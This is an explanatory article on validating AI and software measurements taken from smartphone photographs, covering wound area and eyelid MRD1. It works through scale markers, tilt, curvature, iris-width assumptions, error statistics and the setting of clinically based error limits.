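# Validating AI measurements taken from smartphone photographs before and during clinical use

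## How a smartphone photograph becomes a clinical measurement

Photographic measurement in medicine means calculating a size, distance or angle on a patient's body from a picture. Clinicians have long taken these measurements by hand, with a paper ruler beside a wound or a millimetre ruler in front of an eye. Smartphone software can now do much of this work. It finds the structure in the photograph, works out how many pixels make a millimetre, and calculates the measurement. Newer tools find the structure with a neural network, a program trained on photographs in which people had marked the wound or eyelid.

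Wound clinics use these readings to follow healing. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Digital Area and Depth Measurements of Surface Wounds* (Linden, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that if a wound loses at least 40% of its area within four weeks, that is a reliable sign it will heal completely, while a wound that shrinks more slowly may have stalled. Photographs also let people assess a wound from a distance. Nurses in remote areas can upload pictures of leprosy ulcers to the platform described in *CO2Wounds-V2* (2024). In *A randomised controlled trial of raw honey for the healing of ulcers*, staff in Nigeria took the photographs and blinded assessors in Nepal measured them.

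Eye surgeons use a different measurement, margin reflex distance 1 (MRD1). It is the height of the upper eyelid's edge above the reflection of an examiner's light at the centre of the cornea, the clear front of the eye. A low value points to ptosis, a drooping lid. Chen, Tzeng and colleagues (2021), in *Smartphone-Based Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Prediction for Eyelid Measurements*, take 4 to 5 mm as normal and call 2 to 3 mm moderate ptosis. *Use of electronic health records to examine margin-to-reflex distance* gives a normal range of 2.5 to 5.0 mm, so a lid at 2.8 mm could be classed as either moderate ptosis or normal, depending on the standard. Surgeons rely on MRD1 for diagnosis and for planning operations, and *Oculoplastics and Augmented Intelligence* adds that automated measurement might speed up referrals and fill in patient records. Distance also matters here, because 89%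 of US counties have no oculoplastic surgeon, the specialist who normally takes these measurements, according to Nahass, van der Ende and colleagues (2025) in *Glorbit*.

### From the picture to the number

Suppose a woman at home photographs an ulcer on her shin, and a clinic assistant photographs the face of a man whose left eyelid droops. Both photographs become measurements through the same five stages: capturing the image, finding the structure to be measured, determining the scale, computing the measurement and displaying it.

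The woman first lays a printed card next to the ulcer to supply the scale. *WoundAIssist* (Borst, Riedmann and colleagues, 2026) presents an app for patients like her. A small network on the phone outlines the wound live on the screen, so she can correct the angle, light or focus before she takes the picture. A larger network on a server then measures the wound. The man takes off his glasses, relaxes his mouth and looks straight ahead, following the on-screen guide in Glorbit, a browser app for eyelid measurement. Some programs also check the picture itself. Glandy LID, the commercial eyelid software tested in *Marker-Free, Automated Eyelid Assessment in Thyroid Eye Disease Using Artificial Intelligence* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), rejects photographs that are poorly lit or too blurred. If the camera tilts or the patient squints, looks away or lifts a brow, the picture shows a shape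 that the clinician did not mean to measure. *Smartphone application for wound area measurement in clinical practice* (Biagioni, Carvalho and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier finding that a 20° tilt reduces a wound's measured area by about 10%.

Next the software has to find the ulcer or the eyelid, commonly by segmentation or landmark detection. Segmentation classifies every pixel as inside or outside the structure, producing a filled shape called a mask. *WoundAmbit* (Borst, Dittus and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve networks that segment wounds. Landmark detection instead places a set of defined anatomical points. *AutoPtosis* (2021) uses 16 points around the opening of the eye and five on the iris, then takes the brightest spot near the pupil as the light reflection. *Artificial intelligence to automate assessment of ocular and periocular measurements* (Rana, Beecher and colleagues,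 2024) also trained a landmark network, to measure MRD1 and six other distances. Measuring an area requires a mask, but MRD1 can be measured with either method. *Robust Periorbital Distance Prediction Enables Generalizable Classification of Oculoplastic and Craniofacial Diseases* (Nahass, Hubschman and colleagues, 2024) measures it by segmenting the iris and the visible eye.

Chen and colleagues skipped the outline. Their program crops a square around the light reflection, and a network estimates the measurement in millimetres directly from that square. This is simple to use, but it leaves no marked eyelid for a clinician to check. At the finding stage, networks usually err by marking the wrong thing or missing part of the right one. In the *WoundAmbit* tests, some networks mistook a shoe for a wound or missed part of a wound near the picture's edge.

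Software can convert pixels to millimetres if the photograph includes something of known size. The *WoundAmbit* card has four square markers with 12 mm sides. If one side spans 120 pixels in the woman's photograph, a millimetre is 10 pixels and a square millimetre is 100 pixels. The man has no card on his face, but Nahass, Hubschman and colleagues would assume that his iris is 11.71 mm across. If it spans 234 pixels, there are about 20 pixels to the millimetre. A wrong scale makes the measurement wrong even when the outline is perfect, as happened with one patient in *WoundAmbit* whose card lay nearer the camera than the wound.

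At a scale of 0.1 mm per pixel, if the ulcer's mask holds 84,000 pixels, its area is 840 mm², or 8.4 cm². Borst and colleagues measure length as the longest line across the mask and width as the longest line at right angles to it. At 0.05 mm per pixel, if the edge of the man's eyelid lies 64 pixels above the centre of his iris, his MRD1 is 3.2 mm.

The formula may compute a quantity that is close to the one the clinician means but not the same. For instance, it uses the centre of the iris in place of the light reflection. *A comprehensive system for eyelid analysis using deep learning* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2026), which measures from the centre of the pupil with an infrared camera, puts the resulting offset at tenths of a millimetre. It also measures straight up to the lid, whereas *AutoPtosis* measures to the nearest point of the lid, which can only give the same value or a smaller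 one.

Measuring the ulcer poses a similar problem, since a shin is curved and a photograph is flat. A wound that wraps a quarter of the way round a cylinder appears about 10% narrower when photographed square-on from a distance. The app in *Comparison of 3D and 2D area measurement of acute burn wounds* computes both the flat and the curved area, but it needs a phone or tablet with a depth sensor.

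In the last step, someone reads the result. On the leprosy platform, the nurse sees the photograph beside the marked outline, along with the wound's area, perimeter and earlier readings. The *WoundAmbit* dashboard also lets doctors record whether they approve of the mask, and Glorbit shows the user its distances before storing anything. If a screen shows only a number, a wrong reading looks just like a right one. The display is the last chance to catch this silent failure, but many products have offered little help. *Mobile Apps for Wound Assessment and Monitoring* (Kabir, Samad and colleagues, 2024) rated ten wound apps and found that five had no display of healing over time and only one combined pictures with graphs.

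### Repeatable and wrong

Validation studies describe error with several words that everyday speech treats as synonyms. An invented example shows how their meanings differ. Nurse A measures three ulcers twice with one phone, taking a fresh photograph each time. Nurse B then measures them with a different phone. The tester judges the tool against a reference measurement, which comes from a careful tracing. All areas are in square centimetres.

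| Ulcer | Reference | Nurse A, first reading | Nurse A, second reading | Nurse B, other phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 12.0 | 12.9 | 13.0 | 13.5 |

Bias is the average difference between the tool and the reference. Nurse A's first readings are too large by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 cm², so their bias is 1.0 cm².

Repeatability is the closeness of repeated readings when the operator, phone and conditions stay the same. Nurse A's pairs differ by only 0.1, which is excellent, and yet every one of the readings is wrong by about a square centimetre. Nurse A could photograph the second ulcer ten more times and keep getting about 9 for an ulcer of 8. Only the reference exposes the fault. (The fresh photographs matter as well. A program that processes the same file twice will normally return the same number, which tests nothing.)

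Reproducibility is how closely readings agree when the operator, phone, place or conditions change. Nurse B's readings are 0.4 to 0.6 higher than Nurse A's first readings, which is several times the gap within Nurse A's pairs. Because the nurse and the phone both changed, we cannot tell from the table which one is responsible.

Agreement is how close two methods' measurements of the same patient are, in the units of the measurement. In the table, the tool and the reference differ almost entirely because of bias, but a tool with no bias can still agree poorly, since errors in opposite directions cancel in the average. When Chen and colleagues' eyelid program was run on its test photographs, the average difference from the reference was only −0.004 mm, but the range expected to hold 95% of the differences ran from −0.94 to +0.94 mm. For an individual patient, a difference near either end of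 that range can mean almost a whole grade of ptosis.

Reliability is how well the readings tell patients apart despite measurement error, and it depends on how much the patients differ. The invented ulcers are 4 cm² apart in area, so small errors don't change their order. If they measured 8.0, 8.1 and 8.2 cm², the same errors could change their order, and reliability would be much lower even with the same tool. Reliability is usually measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in readings that comes from real differences between patients.

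Measurements with a high ICC can therefore still have errors that matter in the clinic. Do Khac, Jourdan and colleagues (2021), in *mHealth App for Pressure Ulcer Wound Assessment*, tested the imitoMeasure app on pressure ulcers and found ICCs above 0.97 between raters. But when different raters took two readings of an ulcer, the area had to change by 35% before the change exceeded measurement error. When the same rater took both readings, the threshold was 15% to 19% for length, width and area.

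How much a bias matters depends on how the measurement is used, and sometimes on whether the bias is a fixed amount or a percentage. Suppose an ulcer shrinks from 8.0 to 4.7 cm² in four weeks, a loss of 41%. A tool that always adds 1.0 cm² would measure 9.0 and then 5.7 cm², a loss of 37%, so the wound would appear to miss the 40% mark. A tool that overestimates every area by 10% would still give the correct percentage loss.

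### Who draws the outline

In many wound apps, a person does the hardest step, which is finding the wound's edge. Biagioni and colleagues tested one such app, imitoMeasure, on 85 patients with foot and leg wounds. The phone recognised a printed code that set the scale, the operator traced the wound's border on the screen with a finger, and the app calculated the area. The app's measurements agreed closely with tracings in ImageJ, a standard image-analysis program (ICC 0.978). This is good evidence for the scale, the arithmetic and those operators' tracing, but not for a neural network's ability to find a wound's edge, because the operators marked the borders themselves.

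In the same study, ImageJ had a higher repeat score (0.999) than the app (0.987). But the comparison favored ImageJ, because one person retraced the same picture in ImageJ, while two app operators each worked from a new photograph.

Hand tracing is common, so a reader should check for it first. In the Nigerian honey trial, the assessors painted over each ulcer with a computer mouse. Kabir and colleagues rated ten apps, of which only one outlined the wound fully automatically and six did so partially. Their review recorded no machine learning in the ImitoWound app, but another review, summarised by Borst and colleagues in *WoundAIssist*, lists it among ten apps with automatic AI outlining. Perhaps the reviewers saw different versions. Either way, a reader cannot tell from a product's name whether a study tested hand tracing or automatic outlining, and a validation of the traced version does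 not apply to the automatic one.

In a mixed kind of measurement, software proposes an outline and a person may correct it. Linden and colleagues studied this approach on the MolecuLightDX, a dedicated handheld imager rather than a phone. Three of the six authors work for its manufacturer. Five clinicians measured 33 wounds three times in each of two modes. In manual mode, they traced the wound's edge. In automatic mode, they indicated roughly where the wound was, and the algorithm drew a border they could adjust.

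On printed wound models with crisp edges, the automatic mode roughly halved the variation between users, from 2.2% to 1.2%. On real wounds, users varied by about the same amount in automatic mode (5.3%) as when tracing (5.1%), and the average errors were also close, at 6.6% and 7.6%. The clinicians' corrections may partly explain this. Because the automatic results can include corrected outlines, they show how the algorithm performs with a trained clinician, not how it would perform with a patient who accepts whatever it draws.

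## Stating what is measured and how much error a decision can bear

Before anyone takes a photograph, the tester needs a written claim that the data could disprove. "The app measures wounds accurately" is too vague, because somebody could defend it with almost any result. It leaves open whether the wounds are burns or foot ulcers, whether nurses or patients use the app, and how much error is acceptable. An error of 1 cm² is trivial on a large burn but serious on a small ulcer.

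A complete claim is longer and duller:

> A clinic nurse measures the area inside the wound edge in adults with a diabetic foot ulcer of 1 to 20 cm². The nurse uses version 3 of the app on either of two named phones, with the printed card beside the ulcer. The clinic will compare two readings taken four weeks apart to decide whether the ulcer is healing. Each reading has a typical error of no more than __%.

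The number in the blank depends on the decision, but the other details also shape the study. The measurand, "the area inside the wound edge", needs a rule for where the edge lies, such as whether thin new skin counts as wound. In *Repeatability Characterisation and Error Budget of a Consumer Structured-Light Scanner*, Kumar, Aggarwal and Aleksanyan (2026) cite earlier evidence that finding the margin causes more error than tracing it. In their own experiment, they scanned rigid plastic wound models with a handheld 3D scanner and computed "surface area" without marking the wound, so they got the area of whatever the operator had framed. Their repeated scans gave areas between 65 and 359 cm², whereas a clinician's wound outline typically encloses 1 to 20 cm². These are different measurands, as the authors acknowledge, but both could appear on a screen as "area".

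The patients, the user, the place and the phones belong in the claim because a tool can work for one combination and fail for another. The description can be short. For example, a trial registration reproduced by Syfrah, for a study that estimates blood sugar from face scans, lists the participants (adults living in the community in Jakarta), the occasion (a single assessment at the study visit), the reference (laboratory blood tests) and the cut-offs for a high result.

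A claim about eyelids might concern adults with suspected ptosis, photographed by a clinic assistant with the brow relaxed and the eyes looking straight ahead. Here a single MRD1 reading decides whether the patient sees a surgeon. The ulcer claim depends on a change between two readings, so different errors matter for the two claims. The stated purpose also has legal consequences because regulators judge a product against it.

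### Quantities that nobody can see in the photograph

When a tool outlines an ulcer in a photograph, a clinician can look at the outline and disagree with it. Some tools instead infer a number for something the photograph doesn't show. The software has learned that people who look a certain way tend to have a certain value, and it applies that association to the next person. These inferences need a different kind of test from the one used for outlines.

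Google's PhotoScan estimates body fat from a front and a side photograph. In *Beyond BMI*, Zhou, Charton and colleagues (2026) trained a network on body images made from the MRI scans of 35,323 people, then adapted it with smartphone images of 677 more. No ruler or tracing can serve as the reference for body fat, so they used DXA, a low-dose X-ray scan that distinguishes fat from other tissue. DXA is itself an estimate, and *Beyond BMI* cites a standard error of 1.6 percentage points for it against a more thorough method.

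PhotoScan's body-fat estimates differed from DXA by 2.15 percentage points on average, ignoring the direction of the error. The network also receives each person's sex, height and weight, which already reveal a lot about body fat, so Zhou and colleagues built a second model that used only age, sex, height and weight, with no photographs. Its average error was 3.44 points, which means the photographs removed a bit more than a third of the error. They barely improved estimates of the ratio of trunk fat to hip fat, where the error was 0.107 with photographs and 0.111 without.

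Anyone judging an inferred measurement should look for this comparison, because without it a tool can get credit for accuracy that came from knowing the person's weight. The result for body fat also held up on 132 new people, with an average error of 2.13 points. The uncertainty for one person is still wide. The errors had a standard deviation of 2.90 points, so if DXA gives 30%, PhotoScan will usually give between 24% and 36%.

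A claim that the method tracks change in body fat is harder to support. Since weight is one of the inputs, a person who loses weight may get a lower body-fat estimate even if the photographs contribute nothing. To test tracking, researchers need people whose body fat changed, but only 10 of the 132 participants lost at least 3% of their weight.

Zhou and colleagues then inferred insulin resistance, an early step towards type 2 diabetes, from body composition. This needed another reference, a score calculated from fasting blood tests. They measured performance by the chance that the model ranks a random person with insulin resistance above a random person without it; guessing would score 50%. Age, sex and body mass index gave 69.2%. Adding PhotoScan's estimates raised this to 76.0%, close to the 77.3% from adding DXA. Adding tape measurements of waist and hips instead gave 73.7%, so they may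 provide some of the same benefit. This second model was trained and tested within the same 132 people, by repeatedly holding some of them back, which is an easier test than the one used for the body-fat model. Zhou and Metwally (2026), in *Seeing beyond BMI*, call PhotoScan a research prototype.

An inference can also fail almost completely while producing plausible numbers. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months, and a result of 6.5% or more indicates diabetes. The Comestai app estimates HbA1c from a video of the face by detecting slight colour changes as blood pulses through the skin and combining them with age, sex, weight and height. The video does capture the pulse, but estimating HbA1c from it assumes that years of high blood sugar alter the blood vessels enough to show in the pulse.

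InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Чи може смартфон вимірювати рівень цукру в крові* (2026) describes a study of the app, published in *JMIR Diabetes*. Researchers tested it on 1,085 adults receiving care for obesity, diabetes or high blood pressure at three outpatient centres in Milan. Participants rested for two minutes, then recorded about 90 seconds of video under standard lighting while trained staff supervised. These conditions are more favourable than most people have at home.

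The laboratory average was 6.56% and the app's was 5.59%, a bias of −0.97 percentage points. A worse problem is that the app's average was 5.59% in the normal, prediabetic and diabetic groups alike, while the laboratory average rose from 5.31% in the normal group to 7.50% in the diabetic group. Adding 0.97 to every reading would bring the average error to zero but wouldn't help, because the typical healthy person would then get a reading of 6.56%, just inside the diabetic range.

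The researchers tried adjusting the app's cut-offs to make up for the low readings. The app then caught 55.5% of the people with diabetic-range blood results and correctly cleared 47.7% of the others. A coin toss would get 50% of each group right. Some of the investigators had ties to the developer, including co-founders of the company, which makes such a poor result easier to believe.

HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Based Diagnosis of Hypertension and Diabetes From a Single Facial Video* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from Tokyo, where an algorithm detected diabetes from five-second videos with more than 80% accuracy. The team used a spectroscopic camera, which separates light by wavelength, according to HealthDay (2026), so the result doesn't directly contradict the less hopeful one. They studied only a little over 200 people, a mix of patients and healthy volunteers. The accuracy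 figure means little without the share who had diabetes, because if one person in five had it, a program that labelled everyone healthy would be 80% accurate.

A quantity that is inferred from a photograph, rather than visible in it, needs a laboratory or scanner reference, a comparison with a model that doesn't use the photograph, and separate results for people with low, medium and high values. It also needs testing on new populations, since an association learned in one group may not hold in another. A wound outline can also be wrong in a new clinic, but someone can see that error in the photograph.

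### How much error a healing threshold allows

To fill in the blank in the ulcer claim, the clinic needs to know how much error its decision can tolerate. For diabetic foot ulcers, Kumar and colleagues describe a 53% fall in area at four weeks as the classical predictor of healing by twelve weeks. For venous leg ulcers, they put the figure near 44%. The claim therefore has to state the wound type, because the decision threshold depends on it.

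Suppose an ulcer shrinks from 10.0 to 4.7 cm², a true fall of 53%, and each reading has a coefficient of variation of 10%, meaning that repeated readings scatter around the true area with a standard deviation of 10% of it. The percentage fall depends on the second reading divided by the first, so errors in both readings affect it. If those errors are independent, the ratio has an error of about 14% (the square root of 10² + 10²). About 95% of measured ratios will then lie between 0.36 and 0.62, compared with a true ratio of 0.47, so the measured fall will usually be between 38% and 64%.

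Any tool will misclassify an ulcer exactly on the cutoff about half the time. It's more useful to know how often a tool misclassifies ulcers further from the cutoff. The table shows this for two patients, one whose ulcer truly shrank by 60% and one whose ulcer truly shrank by only 40%.

| Error of each reading | What a true 53% fall usually looks like | Chance that a true 60% fall reads below 53% | Chance that a true 40% fall reads above 53% |
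|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% to 59% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 38% to 64% | 13% | 4% |
| 20% | 18% to 73% | 28% | 19% |

The first patient may get extra treatment for an ulcer that was healing well, while the second may go without treatment that was needed. The clinicians who will act on the readings should decide how often the clinic can accept each mistake, because this is a clinical judgement. Suppose they decide that a true fall of 60% may be measured as less than 53% no more than one time in twenty. The same arithmetic, worked backwards, then gives 7% as the largest acceptable error for each reading, and this figure goes in the blank.

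This limit can also determine who may take the readings. For pressure ulcers, the imitoMeasure app's minimal detectable change (the threshold for a real change) was 15% to 19% with one rater and 35% for area with different raters. If those figures use the common 95% confidence level, dividing them by 2.77 gives an error per reading of roughly 5% to 7% with one rater and 13% with different raters. On that evidence, the app would just meet the limit if the same nurse took both readings but would miss it if two nurses took one each, so the claim should specify that the same nurse takes both.

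Kumar and colleagues made this kind of comparison for their 3D scanner. At the threshold, a 53% fall, the first area is 2.13 times the second. When they rescanned plastic models, which could not change, two readings of the same site could differ by a factor of 4.8. Most of that difference came from how much of the surface the operator captured. Analysing a standard region reduced the factor to 2.13, which is still as large as the threshold. They used one scanner on nine sites and outlined no wounds, so the figures don't apply to wound apps, but any wound app's developer could make the same comparison.

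A tool that overestimates area by the same percentage at every visit, even by 30%, still measures the 53% fall correctly. The scanner software consistently underestimated the true area by about 11%, and Kumar and colleagues point out that this does not affect their ratios. The absolute area is still wrong, which matters if someone uses it to choose a dressing or to decide whether a wound is large enough for a particular treatment.

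The error cancels only if it stays the same percentage of the area as the wound shrinks, and often it won't. If software draws the border 1 mm too far out all the way round, it adds about 11% to the area of a circular ulcer of 10.0 cm² but 17% to one of 4.7 cm², because a smaller wound has more edge for its area. The true 53% fall is then measured as 51%, and the patient misses the threshold.

### One reading against an eyelid cut-off

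With MRD1 there is often no earlier reading to divide by, so measurement error does not cancel. Suppose a clinic refers patients whose MRD1 is below 2.5 mm, the lower limit of one published normal range. A clinic with a different threshold would use it in the same calculation. For Chen and colleagues' nearly unbiased eyelid program, the 95% range of ±0.94 mm corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.48 mm.

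If a patient's lid is truly at 2.0 mm, a reading at least 0.5 mm too high will miss the referral. With a standard deviation of 0.48 mm, this happens about 15% of the time. A patient at 3.0 mm has the same chance of an unnecessary referral. These estimates attribute all the disagreement to the program, but some of it may come from the people who took the reference measurements.

If the clinic will accept one miss in twenty at 2.0 mm, the standard deviation of the errors must be no more than 0.3 mm, so 95% of errors must fall within about 0.6 mm. Chen and colleagues' program wouldn't meet that limit, but it might work well for a looser task, such as separating lids at 1 mm from lids at 4 mm.

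Bias reduces the same half-millimetre margin. If the program has an acceptable spread of 0.3 mm but reads 0.3 mm too high on average, the patient at 2.0 mm typically gets a reading of 2.3 mm, and the chance of a missed referral rises from one in twenty to about one in four. The clinic therefore needs a limit on bias as well as on spread. If the surgeon only wanted to compare the left lid with the right in one photograph, a constant error of 0.3 mm would cancel out, and the limit on bias could be looser.

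### Fixing the limit before the data arrive

Suppose a team tests its wound app without first setting an error limit and finds an error of 9% per reading. It can truthfully report that the error is below 10%, that the ICC is excellent and that the app beats a paper ruler. A reader would conclude that the app had passed. If the team had written down a 7% limit and the reasons for it beforehand, the app would have failed on the same data.

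This can happen without dishonesty, because people who have spent two years on a tool can find good reasons to leave out the blurred photographs or to prefer whichever statistic came out best. Comparisons with earlier work don't solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues find that PhotoScan's error compares well with those of previous photographic methods, which helps a researcher choosing among methods. But a doctor still needs to know whether an error of two or three points of body fat would change what happens to a patient.

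Cut-offs need the same discipline. When researchers adjust a cut-off to suit one group of patients, it partly fits that group's quirks and tends to do less well on the next group. The HbA1c app performed close to chance even with adjusted cut-offs, so the adjustment hardly affects the verdict on it, but adjusting cut-offs could turn a fail into a pass for a borderline tool.

The team should therefore write and date the protocol before taking the first test photograph. The protocol should state the limits for bias and spread, the decision they are based on and which patients count. It should also explain how the team will treat photographs that the app rejects, and what it will conclude if the study is too small to show clearly whether the tool meets the limits. If the tool fails, the team can narrow its claim, for instance to readings by a single nurse, but must then test that claim on new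 patients.

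## Converting pixels to millimetres

A photograph alone does not show how big anything is. A small ulcer near the camera and a large one farther away can cover the same number of pixels, because an object's image shrinks in proportion to its distance. The pinhole camera relation puts this into a formula. It treats the lens as a tiny hole through which light travels in straight lines, and for anything that squarely faces the camera it gives:

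size in pixels = focal length in pixels × true size ÷ distance

The focal length depends on the camera and its zoom. If it is 3,000 pixels, a 10 mm line spans 120 pixels at a distance of 250 mm and 60 pixels at 500 mm.

To convert pixels to millimetres, software needs either the distance from the camera to the wound or eyelid, which a depth sensor can measure, or something of known size in the photograph at that same distance. This can be a printed marker or a part of the body that varies little in size between people, such as the iris.

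The relation works well in practice. Forensic examiners use it in reverse to estimate the distance from camera to face. *Mean human corneal diameter and palpebral fissure lengths as scales* (Healy and Stephan, 2026) gives an example with a 100 mm lens, using an assumed average length of 31.3 mm for the opening between the eyelids. The formula gave a distance of 1.97 m, and the true distance was 2 m.

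### A marker at the wrong height

A printed marker gives the right scale only if it is as far from the camera as the wound. Suppose the camera is 250 mm from an ulcer, but the marker rests on a fold of bandage 20 mm nearer the camera. The marker looks larger than it would beside the ulcer, so the software calculates too many pixels per millimetre. Measured lengths are 230/250 of their true value, or 8% too short. Area depends on the square of length, so it is 15% too small. This mistake spoiled one patient's reading in the *WoundAmbit* tests. If the marker is 20 mm farther away than the ulcer, the measured area is 17% too large.

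Taking the photograph from farther away reduces this error. At 500 mm, the same 20 mm gap makes measured lengths 4% too short and areas 8% too small, but the wound also covers fewer pixels.

These errors matter for the healing decision because the card won't lie at the same height on every visit. A 10 mm gap, photographed from 250 mm, changes the measured area by about 8%. The ulcer claim allowed a typical error of 7% per reading from all causes, so careless placement could use up that whole allowance, leaving none for errors in drawing the outline.

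Biagioni and colleagues therefore tell users to place the printed code level with the wound. This is easy on a flat back but harder on a shin, where a stiff card touches the skin in only one place. *Ways to increase precision and accuracy of wound area measurement* suggests that narrow, flexible rulers may work better on curved skin. *Measuring Surface Area of Skin Lesions with 2D and 3D Algorithms* recommends placing the ruler as close as possible to the wound and parallel to its longest diameter, with the wound in the middle of the picture, where the lens distorts least.

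A second ruler on the opposite side of the wound also helps. If the leg slopes away from the camera, the nearer ruler gives too many pixels per millimetre and the farther one too few, so their average is close to the right scale for the wound between them. *Wound Area Measurement with Digital Planimetry* reports better accuracy and precision with two rulers than with one. The test used wound shapes printed on flat paper, so it provides little evidence about rulers bent round a limb.

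The software also has to find the marker, and it can be less accurate at this than at finding the wound. Cieślak, Reca and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Attention U-Net++ with Class-Specific Ensembles and Bayesian Hyperparameter Optimization*, trained a separate network for each job. Measured by overlap with a hand-drawn outline, where 1 is a perfect match, the wound network averaged 0.97 and the marker network 0.92. Nearly half of the training pictures (163 of 371) had no marker label, which may partly explain the gap. A marker outline that is 4% too long makes the wound's area about 8% too small, however well the software outlines the wound.

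### Tilted and curved surfaces

A surface that slopes away from the camera looks shorter along the slope. At 30°, its length in that direction, and therefore its area, appears 13% smaller. Whether software can correct this depends on whether the marker slopes too.

If the marker lies flat in the same plane as the wound, its square outline appears as a lopsided four-sided shape, which reveals the tilt. The software can then correct the perspective:

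1. It finds the marker's four corners in the picture.
2. It pairs each corner with its true position on the card. For a 12 mm square, these are (0, 0), (12, 0), (12, 12) and (0, 12).
3. It solves for the mapping from picture positions (u, v) to positions in millimetres (x, y), which has the form x = (au + bv + c) ÷ (gu + hv + 1) and y = (du + ev + f) ÷ (gu + hv + 1). There are eight unknowns, and each corner supplies two equations.
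4. It applies the mapping to every point on the wound's outline and calculates the area of the corrected outline.

A marker's four corners are the minimum needed to correct for perspective, so the software cannot detect a misplaced corner from the other three. This makes a small marker beside a large wound risky, because a slight error at the corners grows with distance from the marker.

Some programs skip the correction and take the scale from one side of the marker. With a 30° tilt, the measured area is then 13% too small if that side runs across the slope and about 15% too large if it runs along the slope, so turning the marker by 90° would change the patient's reading.

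No correction helps if the card faces the camera while the wound slopes away, because the card looks square and the software finds no tilt. The wound still measures 13% too small. At a 20° slope, geometry predicts a 6% underestimate, but Biagioni and colleagues cite 10% from an earlier experiment, so something besides the slope probably contributed.

Tilt can be largely corrected when everything lies in one plane. *A Plant Leaf Geometric Parameter Measurement System Based on the Android Platform* tested a phone app on flat printed shapes. At a 45° tilt, which would make a shape's area appear 29% smaller without correction, the app's errors stayed under 2%.

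Bodies are seldom flat, and *Measuring Abdominal Skin‐Surface Distances Using Photos for Perforator Mapping Analysis* (Necker, Cholok and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much error this causes. The researchers wanted to measure distances between blood vessels that surgeons use in breast reconstruction. They photographed a printed grid of dots with an iPhone from about 50 cm, corrected the lens distortion and perspective in Photoshop, and marked the points by hand. No AI was involved, so the experiment tests the scale largely in isolation. Across 465 distances of 30 to 70 mm, 95% of the errors were within ±0.8 mm.

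They then repeated the procedure on 21 rigid abdominal models, 3D-printed from patients' CT scans, with a surgical ruler near the navel for scale. This time 95% of the errors were within ±3.1 mm, a range almost four times as wide as before. Measurements from the photographs were also about 0.5 mm too short on average, as would be expected if the true path is curved and the photograph flattens it.

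Necker and colleagues suspect that curvature contributed to the errors. They noticed larger errors towards the steep sides of the models, but describe this as anecdotal. Differences in height between the ruler and the measured points probably contributed too. With the camera 50 cm from the ruler, two points lying 20 mm below it would appear 4% too close together, an error of 2 mm over 50 mm. The models had no soft skin and did not breathe, so errors could be larger on real abdomens.

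Curvature can also distort healing rates. A flat photograph loses 10% of the width of a wound that wraps a quarter of the way round a shin, but it loses a smaller share as the wound shrinks and wraps less of the shin. If the wound keeps its proportions while its true area falls by 53%, its measured area falls by only about 50%. The patient would then miss the healing threshold even if the outline were perfect and the card well placed.

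### How constant is an iris?

Many eyelid programs take the scale from the iris, which they assume has a fixed width, instead of using a marker. The patient doesn't have to hold or stick on anything, and the iris is at nearly the same distance from the camera as the eyelid.

The weakness of this method is that iris width varies between people. If a man's iris is 12.3 mm wide and the program assumes 11.77 mm, every length it calculates is 4.3% too short. A true MRD1 of 3.0 mm then reads 2.87 mm, a small error compared with the 0.3 mm spread acceptable for the referral decision. But if the inner corners of his eyes are 32 mm apart, the program reports 30.6 mm, which is 1.4 mm too short. The same assumption can therefore be accurate enough for measuring the eyelid but not for measuring distances across the face.

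Programs use different constants to convert pixels to millimetres. Nahass and colleagues use 11.71 mm, a figure that Healy and Stephan trace to a single study of 390 people. *AI-driven Eyeball Exposure Rate (EER) analysis* uses 11.5 mm for its manual measurements, and other work uses 12.2 mm. Switching from 12.2 to 11.5 mm would change a reading from 32 mm to about 30 mm for the same photograph.

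Healy and Stephan pooled 234 studies covering 218,344 adults and found a mean width of 11.84 mm with a standard deviation of 0.79 mm, which would put 95% of adults within about 13% of the mean. The studies used 38 instruments that give different readings, so the spread within one instrument is probably a better guide to how much people vary. That standard deviation is mostly 0.4 to 0.6 mm, which would put 95% of adults within about 7% to 10% of the mean.

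Part of the disagreement is about where the iris ends, because the coloured part fades into the white of the eye across a narrow band. The pooled figure includes the whole band, whereas the "visible iris diameter" stops at its inner edge. The inner edge stands out more in blurry photographs, so a program may measure the smaller width in pixels but convert it using the larger width in millimetres. The cornea is also wider than it is tall (Healy and Stephan cite averages of 11.46 mm across and 10.63 mm down), so a constant for the horizontal width does not fit a vertical measurement.

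Corneal width varies most with age in infancy. In *Changes to intraocular pressure and its correlation with corneal diameter in infants*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) measured 432 healthy Chinese infants with a caliper and found that the cornea grew rapidly in the first year and was close to adult width by the age of two or three. After that, the width hardly changes. *Investigation of ocular biometry in 4– to 9-year-old Chinese children* found no significant change with age, and Healy and Stephan cite only a weak decline among adults, which may come from pale rings that form in older corneas and interfere with the measurements.

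Differences between populations are harder to judge. The average corneal diameters in *Distribution of White-to-White Corneal Diameter and Anterior Chamber Depth* (Chinese patients with myopia) and *Measurements of white-to-white corneal diameter and anterior chamber parameters* (Saudi adults) differ by only 0.3 mm. *Normative data of corneal diameter and palpebral fissure height* (Challa, Jagadeeswaran and colleagues, 2024) reports a much lower average in 1,234 South Indian children, but the researchers used an ordinary ruler marked in whole millimetres. They also cite an average of 11.74 mm for Indian adults, so the ruler may explain some of the difference.

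Disease can invalidate the assumption. In congenital glaucoma, high pressure stretches a young child's eye, and *Epidemiological characteristics and clinical outcomes of primary congenital glaucoma in Xinjiang, China* reports a median width of 13.5 mm. The last column of the table shows the effect on a typical member of each group if a program assumes 11.77 mm.

| People measured | Typical corneal or iris width | Effect on every length |
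|---|---|---|
| Chinese infants, first month | 9.78 mm | 20% too long |
| Chinese infants, 6 to 12 months | 10.86 mm | 8% too long |
| Chinese children, 2 to 3 years | 11.72 mm | under 1% too long |
| Chinese girls, 4 to 9 years | 11.94 mm | 1% short |
| Chinese boys, 4 to 9 years | 12.08 mm | 3% short |
| South Indian children, 4 to 15 years (ruler) | 10.60 mm | 11% too long |
| Chinese patients with myopia | 11.65 mm | 1% too long |
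| Saudi adults | 11.95 mm | 2% short |
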